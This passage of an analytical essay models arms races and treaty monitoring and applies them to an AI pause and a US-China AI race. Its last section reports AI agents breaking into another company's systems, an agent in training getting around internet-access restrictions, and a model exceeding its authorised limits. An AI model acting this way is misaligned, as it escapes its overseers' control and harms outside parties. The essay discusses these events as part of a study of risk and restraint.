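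In Gan's example, cooperation lasts much longer if the leader is ready to restart development. If the leader needs one month to restart after a violation is discovered, cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of 18.9. If it needs two, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Time spent arguing about the evidence would also shorten cooperation, so governments have reason to agree in advance on what counts as proof and how they will respond. But staff and computers kept ready for a restart could also be used for a breakout, so the treaty would need to specify how much readiness it permits.

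Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8. By then, too little time remains for a new breakout to succeed before the pause ends and the leader restarts. This suggests using shorter agreements. If a pause lasts 11 months and the follower needs 12 to catch up, the leader will still be ahead when it ends, even if nobody monitors the follower. However, the follower has no such protection against the leader, and the leader could not safely renew the pause without knowing whether the follower had complied.

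The two countries could also make the agreement more valuable by promising to do the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors check it. Gan estimates that this would reduce the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5, because both countries have more to lose and will pay more for monitoring. The benefit remains if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

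Better security at the leader's laboratories would slow the follower down. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time. Better security doesn't help between equals, and it conflicts with Plan A's proposal to make research public.

Limiting computing power deals with the problem most directly. Gan does not model a joint cap, but growth in computing is the only thing that shortens the window in his model, so freezing the stock of chips would stop the window from shrinking. Slower growth would also help. If computing doubled every nine months, close to the recent growth in AI chip sales, and the other numbers stayed the same, cooperation would last until about month 17 under his formula for equals, instead of month 12.4. A complete freeze would be harder to accept, because customers use the same chips, and it would not stop a secret project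 from finding more efficient algorithms.

The same problem could arise in a low-armament peace. Suppose two countries keep very few drones, but each has civilian factories that could make 8 million a year, and a lead of 100,000 would win a war. A country that secretly converted all its factories would have that lead in under five days. If a treaty limited each country to a tenth of that capacity, building the lead would take 46 days. A rival that needed 30 days to notice and start its own production would then be only about 66,000 drones behind.

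If the treaty then lets the number of factories double every year, the same 30-day delay leaves the rival about 130,000 drones behind after one year, which is too many. The rival would then have to respond within 23 days, and within 11 days a year later, even though neither country had built any more drones. A limit on weapons would therefore work only if the treaty also limited the growth of factories, or if inspectors and governments kept getting faster.

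## When arms races lead to war and when they are contained

If two rivals never reach an agreement, or their agreement collapses, both may build weapons as fast as they can. Gubrud feared that such a race would end in a first strike. Some arms races have ended in war, but others slowed without war.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began to describe the causes of war in equations. His model of an arms race, reviewed by Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, follows the stocks of arms *x* and *y* of two countries:

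*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left sides are the rates at which the two stocks grow. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure how much a country's own stock discourages it from adding more, mainly because of the expense. Richardson called this "fatigue". The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms.

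The arms race stabilises if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that the two sides' combined restraint outweighs their combined reaction to each other. If *kl* is greater, both sides' stocks of arms grow exponentially.

Suppose two identical countries start with 300 weapons each. To save money, each cuts 20 weapons a year for every 100 it owns, so *a* and *b* are 0.2. Each adds ten a year because of grievances. In the stable case, each also adds ten a year for every 100 its rival has, so *k* and *l* are 0.1. In the runaway case, each adds 30 for every 100 its rival has, so *k* and *l* are 0.3.

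| Year | Weapons per country, stable case (*ab* = 0.04, *kl* = 0.01) | Weapons per country, runaway case (*ab* = 0.04, *kl* = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 174 | 987 |
| 20 | 127 | 2,856 |
| 30 | 110 | 7,934 |

In the stable case, each country's arsenal approaches 100 weapons. Because stability depends on the product of *k* and *l*, one country can stop the runaway race alone. If it lowers its reaction from 0.3 to 0.1 while its rival stays at 0.3, *kl* falls to 0.03 and the race settles. But the calmer country ends up with 300 weapons and its rival with 500, which the calmer country will accept only if 300 are enough to deter an attack.

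The effect of cheaper and faster production can be inferred from Richardson's equations, though he did not derive it himself. If weapons cost a quarter as much, the brakes *a* and *b* in the stable case might weaken from 0.2 to 0.05. Then *ab* would be 0.0025, which is less than *kl*, and the stable race would become a runaway one even though neither country had become more hostile. The growth would be slow, with stocks eventually doubling about every 14 years. If faster factories also let each country react ten times as strongly, stocks would eventually double in under nine months.

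The danger comes from cheap weapons, or from governments that speed up building weapons more than they speed up cutting them. Speed alone would not destabilise an arms race. If every number in the equations became ten times larger, a stable race would stay stable and settle ten times sooner.

Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that some new military technologies do not fit the model because they have increasing returns, meaning that each additional unit of effort achieves more than the last. Smith explains that such a race can have several resting points, and that arms control might move two countries from a high one to a low one. Increasing returns also help the strongest country pull further ahead, which gives weaker opponents reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorism. Self-replicating factories would probably have increasing returns until they ran short of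 materials or energy.

The evidence for Richardson's equations is weak. Military spending by the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, as the runaway case predicts, but it would also have done so if each country had been responding to its own generals and arms manufacturers. Smith reports that most surveys find little sign of stable equations of this type in spending data. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

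Richardson's arms-race equations do not model the decision to go to war. He suggested that exponential growth in arms could lead to war, though in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. He said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that does stop to think may decide that it has enough weapons, as the superpowers eventually did with nuclear warheads.

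### Counting races and wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tested the connection between arms races and war on 99 disputes between states. He multiplied the two countries' rates of military growth before each dispute and counted a high result as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71. He concluded that arms races were at least an important early warning of war.

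Critics found two serious faults in Wallace's method. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates, which can make a one-sided build-up look like a race, since rates of 20% and 1% give the same score as rates of 5% and 4%. He also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate war, so most of his evidence came from a few very large wars.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, tried to replicate the result with serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Using a different measure of arms races, he found that three of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (23%), compared with nine of the other 73 (12%). With so few disputes following a race, the gap could easily be due to chance.

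Susan Sample's 1997 paper *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* tried to settle the argument by testing each rival measure of arms races with each rival list of disputes. It found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation to war in every combination, and removing the most controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes after an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8%). A newer data set of 2,324 confrontations between long-standing rivals gives similar figures, 21% and 8%, although its measure of military build-ups is still provisional.

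Wars seem to be about three times as common after arms races, but most disputes that follow a race still end without war. Diehl's figures are fairly close to Sample's, but he had too few cases.

It is unclear whether arms races cause wars, because hostility can lead states both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

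A hypothetical example shows how strongly arms races could correlate with war without causing it. Suppose that 30% of 100 disputes between bitter enemies become wars, as do 5% of 200 milder disputes, and that arms races do not affect either rate. If an arms race precedes 80 of the bitter disputes and 20 of the milder ones, then 25 of the 100 disputes that follow a race become wars, compared with 15 of the 200 others. These rates, 25% and 7.5%, are almost the same as Sample's.

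The studies could also make races look more dangerous than they are because they start with disputes. If a build-up deters a rival from starting a dispute, that success does not appear in the data. But the studies mostly measure how fast military spending grew, while Richardson thought it mattered more whether the growth was speeding up. Few past races resembled those that automated factories might produce, so the historical rate of about one in four is a poor forecast for such races.

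### Attacking before the balance shifts

An arms race can cause a war if one side expects to lose the race. The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic in 1995. Wars are expensive, so there is usually some bargain that both countries would prefer to fighting. But a rising country cannot credibly promise to honour the bargain once it is stronger, so its declining rival may attack at once.

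Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, which yields 10 a year to whoever controls it. A war would cost each of them 10. The first country has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so a war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. Its rival is building weapons that will cut this chance to 30% by next month, when a war will be worth only 20. The rival could offer the first country a share worth 55 today, and both would do better than by fighting. But next month the rival could demand a new division and offer little more than 20, and the first country would have no good way to refuse. Waiting would gain the first country at most one month's benefits, which are less than 1, so it does better to attack now.

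If the same decline took ten years, the first country's prospects would worsen by only 3 a year, and its rival could compensate it from the 10 that the prize yields annually. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to fail in this way, and that several apparently different explanations of war share this mechanism. Fast production is therefore dangerous even if the two countries end up just as well armed, because it leaves no time for compensation along the way.

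The example doesn't explain why the rival would build the weapons when it could foresee the attack. In 2014, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that it often wouldn't if the other side could see what it was doing. An attack becomes likely when the build-up is hard to observe, because the rival may hope to finish in secret and the first country may attack on mere suspicion. Debs and Monteiro applied this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

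Inspectors could therefore protect the inspected country from a mistaken attack, as they could under MAIM. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a government that sees another's nuclear progress imperfectly and waits to attack until the bomb seems close. Bad luck can lead to a surprise bomb or a "mistaken" war. But in the model, better monitoring may also encourage a country to start a programme. A plausible reason is that a government that can see well has less need to attack early, which makes the first stages of a programme safer.

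If nuclear weapons raised each country's losses from a war from 10 to 90, attacking today would be worth 60 − 90 = −30 to the first country, which is worse than letting its rival have everything. It would attack only if it thought that waiting would lead to something even worse, such as its own destruction, or that it could disarm its rival before the rival retaliated.

### Build-ups that reduce the danger

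Intriligator and Brito argued in the 1980s that whether an arms race leads to war depends on its starting point and the course it takes, so some build-ups make war less likely and some disarmament makes it more likely.

A simplified version of their model uses two quantities. Suppose a country needs *m* surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile that its enemy fires first destroys *f* of its missiles on average. If the two countries have *x* and *y* missiles, both deter when

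*x* − *fy* ≥ *m* and *y* − *fx* ≥ *m*

When *f* is below 1, two equal countries deter each other once each has at least *m*/(1 − *f*) missiles. In Schelling's example, *m* is 100 and *f* is 0.5, so each country needs 200. With 150 each, a surprise attack would leave the victim 75, which is too few. If both built up to 300, an attack would leave 150, so this arms race would make them safer.

The same race becomes dangerous if it is uneven. If one country stops at 300 and the other goes on to 450, an attack by the larger force would again leave the smaller one with only 75. Two countries that want to become safe by building up their forces therefore have to build at roughly the same pace, and each has to know how large the other's force is. Some countries may decide that reaching safety would cost too much and go to war at the start instead.

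If *f* is 1 or more, no number of missiles makes two equal countries safe. In theory, *f* rose above 1 when engineers put several warheads on one missile, since a single missile could then destroy two or three others in their silos. Missiles hidden in submarines kept *f* low for the force as a whole. In Gubrud's mingled fleets, *f* might be high for every weapon, in which case building more would not make either side safer.

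Intriligator and Brito's argument is the best reason to doubt that a runaway arms race must end in war, but it depends on both countries first getting through the dangerous period when they have few weapons. Cheap weapons could shorten that period, but a country with a temporary lead during it would have a strong reason to attack before its rival caught up.

### Dreadnoughts and missiles

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Britain's policy was to have a navy as large as the next two combined. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much better than older ones that Britain's large existing fleet gave it less of an advantage, and Germany could hope to catch up. In 1909, after a public panic about German shipbuilding, the British government approved eight new battleships in one year instead of the four it had planned.

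British and German ministers failed to agree on naval limits in 1912, partly because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. But Germany could not keep up with Britain at sea and also pay for its army. From about 1912 it gave the army priority, and in 1914 Britain still had a clear lead in modern battleships. Expense had slowed the naval race before the war began, much as Richardson's model allows.

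The race had still done harm by helping to turn Britain against Germany and towards France and Russia. Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, wrote after the war that great armaments lead inevitably to war, and Richardson quoted him. That would mean the race caused the war, but most of the immediate danger came from the armies. Russia was expanding its army and building railways towards Germany, and expected to finish in about 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, repeatedly said that if war had to come, it had better come soon. Historians disagree about how much this fear of decline influenced Germany's decisions in July 1914, but the fear closely matches Fearon's argument.

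History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* blames the Second World War on the failure of Britain, France and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan in the 1930s. But even in this case, the arms race gave Hitler a reason to go to war early, because his lead would shrink once his enemies rearmed in earnest.

The Cold War race lasted far longer than the naval race and produced much more destructive weapons, but the superpowers never fought each other directly. Some American officers in the early 1950s wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many bombs, but Eisenhower's government rejected preventive war as policy in the mid-1950s. By the 1960s neither side could hope to escape retaliation, so falling somewhat behind no longer threatened either with defeat. German leaders in 1914, by contrast, believed they could win a war if they fought soon but might lose one later.

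Deterrence was probably the most important difference between the two cases, but the superpowers also shared no border and disputed little territory. Luck may have played a part too, since they came close to war over Cuba. Sample's later work suggests that nuclear weapons weaken the link between arms races and war in general, which supports the deterrence explanation. This is encouraging for two countries that keep retaliatory forces, but much less so for two that have given them up or never built them.

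### The race for advanced AI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) applies these questions to the United States and China. It identifies three dangers for a country that races: its rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

War could come from uncertainty about who is ahead. AI capabilities are so hard to measure that two countries might both believe they would win. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its forces. And if AI began to improve itself rapidly, a country could fear falling hopelessly behind within months, and shifts like that make preventive war attractive.

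Rendall and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a preventive war is likely at present. Leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, citing the precedent of the United States risking nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Fearon is less worried that AI could undo deterrence because he expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

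In an AI race, developers could lose control of their own systems, a danger that earlier arms races did not have. A race leaves less time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and it rewards whoever takes the least care. If ten developers each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would go ahead with such a system.

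Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could give up part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and Washington would care enough about safety to slow down. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they doubt that China is racing. The United States, for its part, has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a country determined to win would be unlikely to do.

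In Richardson's terms, the fear of losing control could restrain an arms race. An AI system that its owner cannot control directly threatens the owner, whereas a missile in a silo burdens the budget. A government or company that believed this would have a reason to slow down even if its rival did not. This is again an inference, but some events of 2026 allow a rough test.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and that OpenAI paused training and other work with tools on its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised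 limits in tests.

That month Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, but neither company promised to slow down alone.

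These pauses show that a developer will accept some delay when its own systems have just done something alarming. They are weak evidence of restraint under competition, because they were short or limited to particular work, and OpenAI began to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, a few weeks after the first pause. In February, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. The commitment therefore no longer covered a close race, which is the position two equal powers would be in. A company that stayed paused while a competitor released a clearly better model would be much stronger evidence that fear of losing control can contain a race.
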